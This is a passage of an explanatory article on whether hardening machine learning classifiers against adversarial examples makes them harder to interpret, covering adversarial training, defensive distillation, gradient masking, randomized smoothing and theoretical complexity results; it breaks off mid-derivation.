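# Adversarial robustness and interpretability in machine learning models: when hardening a model makes it harder to explain

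## What robustness and interpretability mean, and why they might conflict

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone slightly alters its input to fool it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model reaches its outputs. Engineers can harden a model by changing it or its training so that it resists such alterations. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model harder to explain.

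Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog" and loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". A classifier in effect divides the space of possible inputs with a decision boundary and assigns each input a class according to which side it falls on. Robustness depends on how far inputs lie from that boundary, and interpretability is roughly a matter of whether anyone can describe where the boundary runs and why.

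### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how researchers put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misidentified them, though a driver would still recognize the signs. Attacks on digital images can be subtler. The attacker shifts the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice but large enough to change the classifier's output.

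The same thing can happen without images, in tabular data such as spreadsheets. A hypothetical lender's model might add two points for every thousand dollars of savings, subtract five for every open credit card, and so on, approving applicants who score at least 50. An applicant who is likely to default scores 46, and the model rightly refuses her. She closes one card, applies again and scores 51, though her ability to repay hasn't changed. Models that add up weighted features in this way are called linear classifiers, and they were attacked early. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004, about nine years before researchers found an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

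"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring the change. Suppose an input has three features and the attacker changes them by 3, −4 and 0. The three common norms give three different sizes:

- ℓ0 counts the features that changed, so the size is 2.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, √(9 + 16) = 5.
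- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature, here 4.

An ℓ∞ budget suits faint noise over a whole image, since it lets every pixel change slightly. An ℓ0 budget suits the stickers, or the applicant with her one closed card, because it limits how many features change but not how much each one changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ℓ∞ as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures of similarity to later research. These budgets are harder to apply to tabular data. A thousand dollars and one credit card have no common unit, so somebody has to choose a scale, and the applicant cannot change some entries, such as age. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar difficulty with network traffic, where attacks designed for continuous data like images produce inputs that could not occur.

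For a given norm and ε, measured robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within that budget. A stronger attack might succeed where those tried failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that their inventors tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke.

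### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its average loss is small. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x whose true label is y. Adversarial training replaces each clean input with the worst version of it that the budget allows. The objective of Mądry and colleagues is, in slightly simplified notation,

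$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and δ is the attacker's change to the input. The size of that change, ‖δ‖, is measured in a chosen norm such as ℓ∞ and may not exceed ε. The maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The expectation 𝔼 averages that worst loss over the data, and the minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average low. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked inputs with their correct labels, and attacks again because the old attacks no longer fit the updated model.

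If the worst-case loss is small at every input, no permitted attack succeeds, and this is the appeal of the formulation. The trouble is that the inner maximum has no easy exact solution for a neural network, whose loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which has become the usual attack both in training and in testing. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

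1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every feature, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply.
3. Move every feature by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
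5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y;\,\theta)\right)$$

where Π with the subscript ε is the projection back to within ε of the original input, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist which it never finds. A model that withstands PGD therefore has good evidence in its favour and no proof.

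Adversarial training is one of several ways to harden a model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), also lists cleaning the input before it reaches the model, modifying the network's structure, and using separate detectors to flag suspicious inputs. There is no reason to expect all of these methods to affect interpretability in the same way.

### Four things that go by the name of interpretability

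Definitions of interpretability differ. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, distinguishes explainability, a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, from interpretability, the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Liu and colleagues instead adopt a definition of interpretability as the ability to explain a model in terms a person can understand. Neither definition is enough to determine whether a model has become harder to explain, because that depends on the kind of explanation someone wants, and at least four kinds are in use.

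Some models are small enough to understand by reading them. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives shallow decision trees and linear models as examples of inherently interpretable models. The invented lender's points system is another, because the list of points is the whole model and needs no further explanation. Such models become harder to explain as they grow. A decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input, is easy to follow when it has four possible endings, but one with four thousand is too large to follow in practice.

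For models too large to read, researchers produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method supplies after training. Many such methods rest on the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each input feature. Liu and colleagues set out the reasoning. Near an input x₀, the model's score for class c behaves approximately like a linear model,

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^{\top}(x - x_0)$$

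and the weights w_c are the input gradient at x₀. Large weights mark the features that matter most to the prediction there. When the input is an image, one can shade each pixel by the size of its weight, and the result is a saliency map. "Harder to explain" can then mean two different things. The map may turn into speckle from which a viewer can make out nothing, or it may lose faithfulness, which is to say that it no longer reflects what the model computes. A map can be tidy and unfaithful at once, so a test of the one is no test of the other.

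Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, describe counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change, which is very nearly the definition of an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues write one common form of attack as a search for the input closest to the original, x₀, that the model assigns to a different, chosen class. A search for a counterfactual explanation can use the same formula, but the attacker wants the decision to change while the facts that should govern it stay the same, whereas the honest applicant wants to learn what to improve. In this sense, a model becomes harder to explain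 when the smallest change that works is larger, more difficult to make or out of the person's power. Hardening aims to ensure that small changes do not alter decisions, so a conflict with robustness looks likely.

The last kind of explanation is a reverse-engineered mechanism. Researchers work out what a network's internal parts respond to and try to show how those parts combine to produce the output. Liu and colleagues have a broader category, "model-level interpretation", for work that examines components and internal states, whereas saliency methods examine only inputs and outputs. A network is harder to explain through its mechanism if the explanation needs more parts, if single parts do several unrelated jobs, or if the recovered mechanism reproduces less of the network's behaviour.

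### The claimed trade-off, and the case against it

The idea that robustness and interpretability conflict has some official support. Vassilev and colleagues state in the NIST taxonomy that "There are trade-offs between explainability and adversarial robustness", and add that it "may not be possible" to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once. In his slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) calls this impossible and gives explainability versus adversarial robustness as one of two examples.

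The support for the claim is thin. The taxonomy offers no mechanism for it and cites two works, one, judging by its title, about interpretability and fairness, and the other about health-data privacy. The entry for the second work lists two different document identifiers, which leaves some doubt about which article is meant. The Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, mentions possible trade-offs of interpretability with privacy and with predictive accuracy, and a tension between accuracy and robustness, but not one between robustness and interpretability. The taxonomy's claim is therefore best read as a report that people believe in the trade-off. There are three independent reasons for believing in it, all from other sources.

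On what one may call the obscurity hypothesis, defences work by obscuring the decision boundary, and they obscure it from everyone. The argument starts from the fact that attackers and explainers use the same gradient. If the loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the score f_c for the correct class, then, as Liu and colleagues show,

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{f_c(x_0)}\,\nabla_x f_c(x_0)$$

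The attack direction is the input gradient multiplied by a negative number, and the same gradient serves as the explanation. A defence that makes this gradient useless to an attacker should therefore also spoil any saliency map that relies on it. The defence may do this while leaving the decision boundary too close to the input, an effect known as gradient masking. This argument applies only to certain defences. Adversarial training, for example, requires a working gradient at every step and does not rely on hiding it.

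The complexity hypothesis is that a robust model has to be more complicated than an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues write that a robust decision boundary can be "significantly more complicated" than one that merely separates the clean data. An ordinary classifier has to put each data point on the correct side of the boundary, while a robust one must also put everything within ε of the point on that side. Under ℓ∞, this region is a box around the point. A straight line that separates all the points may still cut through some of the boxes, and then the boundary has to bend around them. A decision tree needs more splits to represent each bend, so a tree that was once readable may become too large for a person to read. If the classes lie far apart compared with ε, however, the straight line misses the boxes and robustness requires no added complexity.

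The fragility hypothesis holds that small, simple models that people can read are easy to attack, so anyone who needs robustness has to give them up. People tend to conflate two arguments for it. The structural argument is that if a tree decides a case on a single threshold, an applicant just below it needs to change only one number, whether or not she has seen the tree. The disclosure argument is that an applicant who can read the lender's points system knows which card to close. Vadillo and colleagues warn that explanations of a black-box model can likewise help an adversary design more effective attacks. The structural argument is the one to test, because the disclosure argument is weaker than it looks as a case against simple models in particular. It applies to any model that comes with an informative explanation, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that need no explanation,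 only the chance to submit inputs and observe the answers.

The rival legibility hypothesis holds that hardening makes a model easier to explain because it removes exactly what people cannot understand. Vassilev and colleagues mention that adversarial examples may exist because image classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but do not match human perception. One example would be a faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of cats. An attacker can add or erase such a texture with a small change to the image, so during adversarial training it stops reliably predicting the label. The model then has to rely on patterns that are too large to erase and that people can also see, such as the shape of an ear. If this is right, an adversarially trained classifier should have cleaner saliency maps than a standard model, one trained only on clean inputs.

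Features that are too large to erase may not be visible to a person. The link is plausible for photographs, where the budget approximates what the eye can detect, but a column of account balances has no feature as recognisable as a cat's ear. Cresswell argues that in data other than photographs, the features that survive adversarial training need not be ones people recognise, and that the training can then make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful.

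## Defences that hide the gradient or add parts to the model

The obscurity hypothesis fits some defences much better than others, and it best fits those that only mask the gradient. Defensive distillation is a well-documented example, although its inventors did not intend it to work that way.

### Defensive distillation

A neural network classifier usually computes one raw score, called a logit, for every class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

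$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
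2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training example. An untidy 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

They expected the softer labels to make the network smoother and less overconfident, and the first results were impressive. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack that could change up to 112 pixels made an ordinary network output the attacker's chosen wrong digit 95.89% of the time. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

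Their argument relied partly on a derivative showing that, if the logits stay fixed, a higher T reduces the rate at which each probability changes with each pixel. But training does not keep the logits fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at temperature T can cancel the division by making its logits about T times larger. They found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the enlarged logits, so the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and small changes to the input barely affect them. Papernot and colleagues had seen this effect and considered it a success. The distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR10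 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had made the network no more secure. Once they had adjusted the attack for the size of the logits, it succeeded on 96.4% of the digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of the digits against an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for distilled networks, so the difference doesn't show that distillation made the network less secure. Some of the inventors later revised the method to avoid gradient masking, and according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

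### A blank map and an unmoved boundary

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between the two logits. Enlarging the logits multiplies z by some factor k. The hypothetical lender's points system can show what this does to an explanation. Let z be the number of points an applicant has above the pass mark of 50, divided by ten, and let the lender report σ(kz) as the probability that she will repay. She has 70 points, so z = 2. The slope of the reported probability is

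$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\sigma(kz) = k\,\sigma(kz)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(kz)\bigr)$$

With k = 1 the probability is 0.881 and the slope is 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105. With k = 20 the probability is σ(40), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. In the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, a value that close to 1 rounds to 1. The computer therefore stores σ(40) as exactly 1, calculates 1 − 1 = 0 and returns a slope of zero instead of the exact value, about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

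| | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability | 0.881 | 1 |
| Computed slope in z | 0.105 | 0 |
| Gradient for savings, per $1,000 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Gradient for credit cards, per card | −0.052 | 0 |
| Points needed for approval | 50 | 50 |
| New cards that would lead to refusal | 5 | 5 |

The boundary, z = 0, and the nearest adversarial example have not moved. Five new cards would still get the application rejected. But a gradient explanation of the probability gives savings and cards zero weight, and for a photograph, the saliency map would be blank.

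The gradient can be hidden even in a model with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Their gradients were zero, and the study traced the problem to floating-point arithmetic in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

A simple fix is to take the gradient of the raw score z instead of the probability. The weights are then 0.2 for each thousand dollars of savings and −0.5 for each card. Multiplying z by 20 multiplies both weights by 20, so their ratio does not change. Explanation methods often use the raw score already. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), for example, describes gradient saliency as the derivative of the logit. For two classes, this seems to solve the problem completely, provided that the person explaining the model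 can see the raw score. An outside auditor who receives only the output 1 cannot make the correction.

When a network has several classes, the gradient of a single logit can mislead. Darkening a pixel may raise the logit for "7" but raise the logit for "1" even more. A map of the "7" logit then marks the pixel as support for "7", although darkening it reduces the lead of "7" over "1". Carlini and Wagner found this fault in the original attack on distilled networks, which used the logits and treated every change in them as equally important. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is a better guide to why the network chose "7" over "1".

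Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared input gradients across several defences. On two of their three datasets, the fast gradient sign method usually left images unchanged when applied to a distilled network, because the gradient rounded to zero, but images altered to fool other networks fooled the distilled one too. The distilled network's saliency maps were not blank, because they used the log-probabilities of all classes, including unlikely ones, whose gradients do not vanish. However, the maps looked no easier to interpret than a standard model's.

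The defence that they favoured, gradient regularization, also makes gradients small. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$L + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2^2$$

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The network has to become less sensitive to its inputs during training, and Ross and Doshi-Velez thought its maps smoother and more intuitive, though they made no quantitative claim. In a pilot study with 11 people, they also showed digits altered to fool each network. The participants took the altered digit for the attacker's intended one in 16.4% of cases for the regularized network, 2.0% for the standard one and none for the distilled one. Small gradients are therefore no sign in themselves that a defence has obscured the model.

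### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from how someone has designed a defence. They distinguish three kinds, and each would spoil a saliency map differently:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step without a useful slope or is numerically unstable. Rounding the colours of an image is such a step. It works like a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so a gradient of zero is mathematically correct and still useless as an explanation.
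- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in the treatment of the input. Two maps of the same photograph will differ.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence puts the input through many rounds of computation. The slopes multiply until the map is blank or a few enormous values swamp it.

The three researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of all nine had claimed, but not proved, that the defences were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, recodes pixel values. Its inventors had combined it with adversarial training, but the combination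 had a robust accuracy of 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

Athalye and colleagues attacked these models by replacing the missing or misleading gradients with approximations and averages. These substitutes worked well enough to find adversarial examples, so they must have carried real information about which changes to the input would move the output. Although Athalye and colleagues did not study explanations, the same substitutes can be used to make saliency maps. The obscurity hypothesis holds for standard tools applied to these models in the standard way, but that doesn't mean the models have become impossible to explain.

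### Ensembles, purifiers and random transformations

Some defences also add parts, and a complete explanation has to cover those parts even when the gradient is available.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. If it averages their scores, its gradient is the average of their gradients, so a saliency map only takes longer to compute. An ensemble is much harder to read directly. With ten decision trees of four leaves each, a reader has to learn forty leaves and up to 4¹⁰ (just over a million) combinations of them. An ensemble may also add little security, since Athalye and colleagues remark that ensembles of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest member. Ross and Doshi-Velez were more hopeful about using ensembles against attackers who cannot see inside the model, because different adversarial examples fooled their adversarially trained and gradient-regularized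 networks.

A purifier, g, cleans the input before the classifier, f, receives it, so the output is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original input is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f\big|_{g(x)}$$

where J_g records how every pixel of the cleaned image depends on every pixel of the original. A map of the classifier alone covers only the second factor. It shows which parts of the cleaned image mattered, but the cleaned image is not the one that anybody submitted, and the purifier may have removed a detail or painted one in. Explaining the decision thus requires an account of the purifier too, which may itself be a large neural network. PixelDefend, one of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, uses an image generator to search near the input for a more probable image.

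Gradients through purifiers have also proved unreliable in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that researchers found incorrect gradients in purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The researchers also supplied a tool that computes the gradients correctly. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress an image and reconstruct it. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack's success. A saliency map based on that gradient would presumably be no better than noise. The same study found real gains from purifiers that reconstruct images more realistically, so masking doesn't explain everything purifiers achieve.

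Random transformations raise a different problem, because each decision then depends partly on chance. One defence that Athalye and colleagues defeated rescales an image 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330 and places it at random in a frame 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 arrangements. An explanation of a single decision should describe the arrangement that the system drew, which requires a record of it, while an explanation of the model's general behaviour should describe the average over all arrangements. A lender using a defence like this might refuse a borderline applicant on Monday and approve her on Tuesday with the same facts, and an honest explanation would have to include the random draw.

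### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes the average itself the model. It adds random noise η to the input many times and averages the base network's scores:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,s^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The attraction is a guarantee, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight proof. In the version that Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, set out, p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged scores, and no change with an ℓ2 size below

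$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the decision. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Since nobody can compute the averages exactly, the guarantee in practice rests on samples and holds with high probability.

The saturated lender, with k = 20, shows how smoothing differs from masking. With noise of s = 1 added to z, about 97.7% of the noisy copies at z = 2 land above the pass mark, so the averaged score is about 0.977. Its slope is about 0.055, compared with zero for the unsmoothed model, so smoothing has restored a usable gradient. R is 1.99, close to the true distance to the boundary, which is 2.

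The gradient of the smoothed model also has a simple form. *GSmooth* (2022) includes the derivation, which moves the derivative inside the average:

$$\nabla\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\nabla f(x+\eta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\eta_i)$$

The sum on the right also gives a popular kind of saliency map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents a method that makes n noisy copies of an image, computes a saliency map for each and averages the maps. A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network therefore estimates the plain gradient of that network's smoothed version, as long as both use the same noise and the same score.

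This affects how faithful a smoothed map is. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that smoothing a map may hide an ordinary network's sensitivity to background pixels, which an attacker can still exploit. The objection is much weaker when the smoothed network makes the decisions, because the averaging is then part of the model being explained. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes the related criticism that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies fall outside the valid range of inputs and add noise of their own to the map. If a smoothed classifier uses those copies, they also influence its decision.

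The match is exact only when the model averages probabilities or other smooth scores. Many smoothed classifiers instead count how often the base network votes for each class. Each vote is constant almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients of the votes gives zero, even though the share of votes has a gradient.

Kaur and colleagues tested what smoothed gradients look like on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They repeatedly changed an image in the direction that raised the score of a chosen class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The image only became grainy with a standard network, but with a smoothed network it took on visible features of the chosen class, as it also does with an adversarially trained one. More noise tended to produce a single coherent object instead of scattered features, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. They judged the images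 by eye. Their base network was also trained on noisy images, which *SmoothGrad* reports cleans up saliency maps by itself, so the averaging may not explain the whole effect.

A model that people read directly gets no comparable benefit. Smoothing a small decision tree, for example, makes its answer an average over many noisy runs, so no single path through the tree explains that answer.

### Testing for gradient masking

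Anyone who uses a gradient as an explanation should first find out whether it is masked. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
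- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers came to treat it as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that it cannot be the basis of a conclusive test. Researchers still use the signs as partial evidence. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites as partial evidence against gradient masking that attacks borrowed from other models did worse than direct ones. It leaves testing with the full AutoAttack suite, a fixed set of complementary attacks, for later work. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

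A check in *DRIFT* (2025) is more directly useful to someone explaining a model. It measures the size of the input gradient, then moves the input a tiny distance in ten random directions and compares the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. This comparison also tests whether a saliency map is faithful close to the input. Both measurements are necessary because the comparison alone can miss masking. For the lender at z = 2 with k = 20, the gradient predicts no change and a small nudge produces none, so only the gradient's size reveals the masking.

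*Auto-ART* describes the treatment of gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds that no single procedure covers fixed models, randomized models, models that combine text with images, and agents. It also cites work that traced inflated robustness figures for TRADES, a relative of adversarial training, to masking under certain training settings. Even an adversarially trained model therefore needs to be checked for masking before its gradients are used as explanations.

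## When a robust decision boundary must be more complicated

Three points in a plane are enough to show that the complexity hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others. Two negative examples are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a positive example is at (0, 0.3). The rule "positive if y is at least 0.15" classifies all three correctly. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower the positive point to y = 0.1, where the rule classifies it as negative, and raise either negative point to y = 0.2, where the rule classifies it as positive, so the rule's robust accuracy is zero.

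No other straight line works either. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a square 0.4 wide around it. A line that keeps both negative squares on one side also keeps everything between them on that side, up to y = 0.2, and the positive square reaches down to y = 0.1. A decision tree with two splits works if it classifies inputs as positive when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and as negative otherwise. The original points are all 0.5 away from the nearest split.

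Whether the tree needs its second split depends on the budget:

| ℓ∞ budget | Simplest robust classifier |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | One rule: y at least 0.15 |
| From 0.15 to just under 0.5 | Two splits on x |
| 0.5 or more | None, because squares of opposite classes meet |

The single rule classifies the middle point as positive because y is high, whereas the robust tree does so because x is near zero. The tree's explanation is one split longer, but few people would find it harder to follow.

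### Three meanings of complexity

People who argue about whether robustness requires complexity often have different quantities in mind:

- Parameter count is the number of adjustable numbers in the model.
- Boundary shape is a matter of how many pieces or bends the decision boundary has.
- Length of description is the size of the shortest full account of the model in terms that its reader knows.

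A high parameter count does not imply a complicated boundary, since a network with a million parameters can compute the rule "y at least 0.15". A boundary with more pieces can also have a short description. The two-split tree has two boundary lines instead of one, but a reader who knows absolute values can write its rule as |x| < 0.5, which is no longer than the original rule.

Description length matters most for models that people read directly, such as decision trees, where the number of splits approximates it reasonably well. Parameter count matters much less. Nobody can read a network of ten thousand parameters, so a network of a million is hardly less readable, although someone reverse-engineering it may have more features to identify. Yet most of the experimental evidence for the complexity hypothesis concerns parameter count.

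### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters (2 in the first layer and 4 in the second), followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units. Small networks learned to classify clean digits accurately under ordinary training, but under adversarial training with PGD they gave the same answer for every image.

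Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read approximate figures off the resulting graph. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, the score for always guessing the same one of ten digits, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The jump came at four times the original scale. Each doubling of scale roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the smallest network must have had about 13,000, well below the number at which accuracy jumped.

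Adding capacity was not enough to make a network fully robust on CIFAR10. A network ten times wider than the original scored 95.2% on clean photographs after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean photographs and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

These failures don't prove that a small network cannot be robust, because training may have missed a solution that exists. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that engineers can get small robust models by training large ones and then pruning them, or deleting some of their parameters. It argues that small networks often have good robust settings that adversarial training misses when it uses the full budget from the start, and it recommends raising the budget gradually. Part of the extra capacity is therefore needed for training, and the finished model may not need it.

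More recent results are also mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tended to resist PGD and three other gradient attacks better, but that making a model simpler could still help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's scores. The difference may come from the kind of change Pixle makes, but gradient masking could also explain part of a gain that appears only against gradient attacks.

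### Nakkiran's two constructions

The square-and-line argument comes from a sketch by Mądry and colleagues. Nakkiran (2019) supplied proofs for two artificial problems in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. Nakkiran reasoned that robust classifiers presumably exist, since humans seem to classify images robustly. Engineers might be failing to find them because they search among classifiers that are too simple.

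In the first construction, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n features independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add up the features and output the sign of the total. With n = 10,000, the total leans towards the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is right about 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to ½ on every feature barely changes this accuracy, because it mostly cancels out. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can push every feature in the same direction and shift the total by 5,000.

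Nakkiran proved that for any budget between 0.02 and 1, every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed amount, however many features there are. (The original gives 0.01 as the lower limit, apparently because of a slip in calculating 0.51 − 0.49.) At a budget of ½, this amount is only about 11%, partly because the proof also has to cover classifiers that are robust but inaccurate. For example, a classifier that uses a single feature withstands every attack within this budget but is right only 51% of the time.

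A second theorem covers linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, and shows how accuracy and robustness trade off among them:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

The exponent γ depends on the budget and is about 0.16 when the budget is ½. A classifier of this kind that misclassifies 1% of clean inputs must therefore misclassify at least 52% of attacked ones.

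The robust solution is to round every feature to −1 or +1 before adding. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The classifier also has no useful gradient, like some failed defences with shattered gradients, but here the robustness is real because the attacker's changes are too small to move an input across the boundary. Rounding adds only one short instruction to the classifier's description, but it makes the boundary far more complicated than a flat plane. With three features, the boundary divides space into eight octants and assigns four to each class, and with n features there are 2ⁿ regions.

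The second construction is more damaging to readability. Each input contains n random yes-no features, and the label is a function g of them that no fast program can predict much better than by guessing. A function chosen at random will almost certainly do. The input also contains the label itself, written faintly in one extra feature as either 0 or ε. An ordinary classifier needs only to read that feature. An attacker with budget ε can erase it, and then the classifier has to work out g from the other features. Any classifier must either run for a time exponential in n or be wrong under attack about half the time. (In the formal version, Nakkiran hides the label in the differences between pairs of features, so that no single feature stands out.)

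For a random g, the description grows as fast as the running time. No formula is much shorter than the full table of answers, which has about a billion entries for 30 yes-no features.

| Problem | Boundary without robustness | Robust boundary | Description of the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, budget 0.2 | One line | Two parallel lines | One more split |
| Noisy copies of the label | One flat plane | Faces between 2ⁿ regions | One more instruction: round first |
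| Faint label beside a hard function | One threshold | Up to 2ⁿ regions with no pattern | A table of 2ⁿ answers |

Nakkiran's theorems show that robustness can require a more complex classifier, but not how often. The first two cover linear classifiers, so they apply to the hypothetical lender's points system but not to decision trees. The third covers every classifier with limited running time, but it relies on a function so hard that Nakkiran conceded it is "unlikely to appear in Nature". A more realistic version would use a function that is hard only for networks of a particular size.

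### How large a robust network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general result, which they call the universal law of robustness. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. A small L means that small changes to the input have small effects. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples with d features each, the law is

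$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1:

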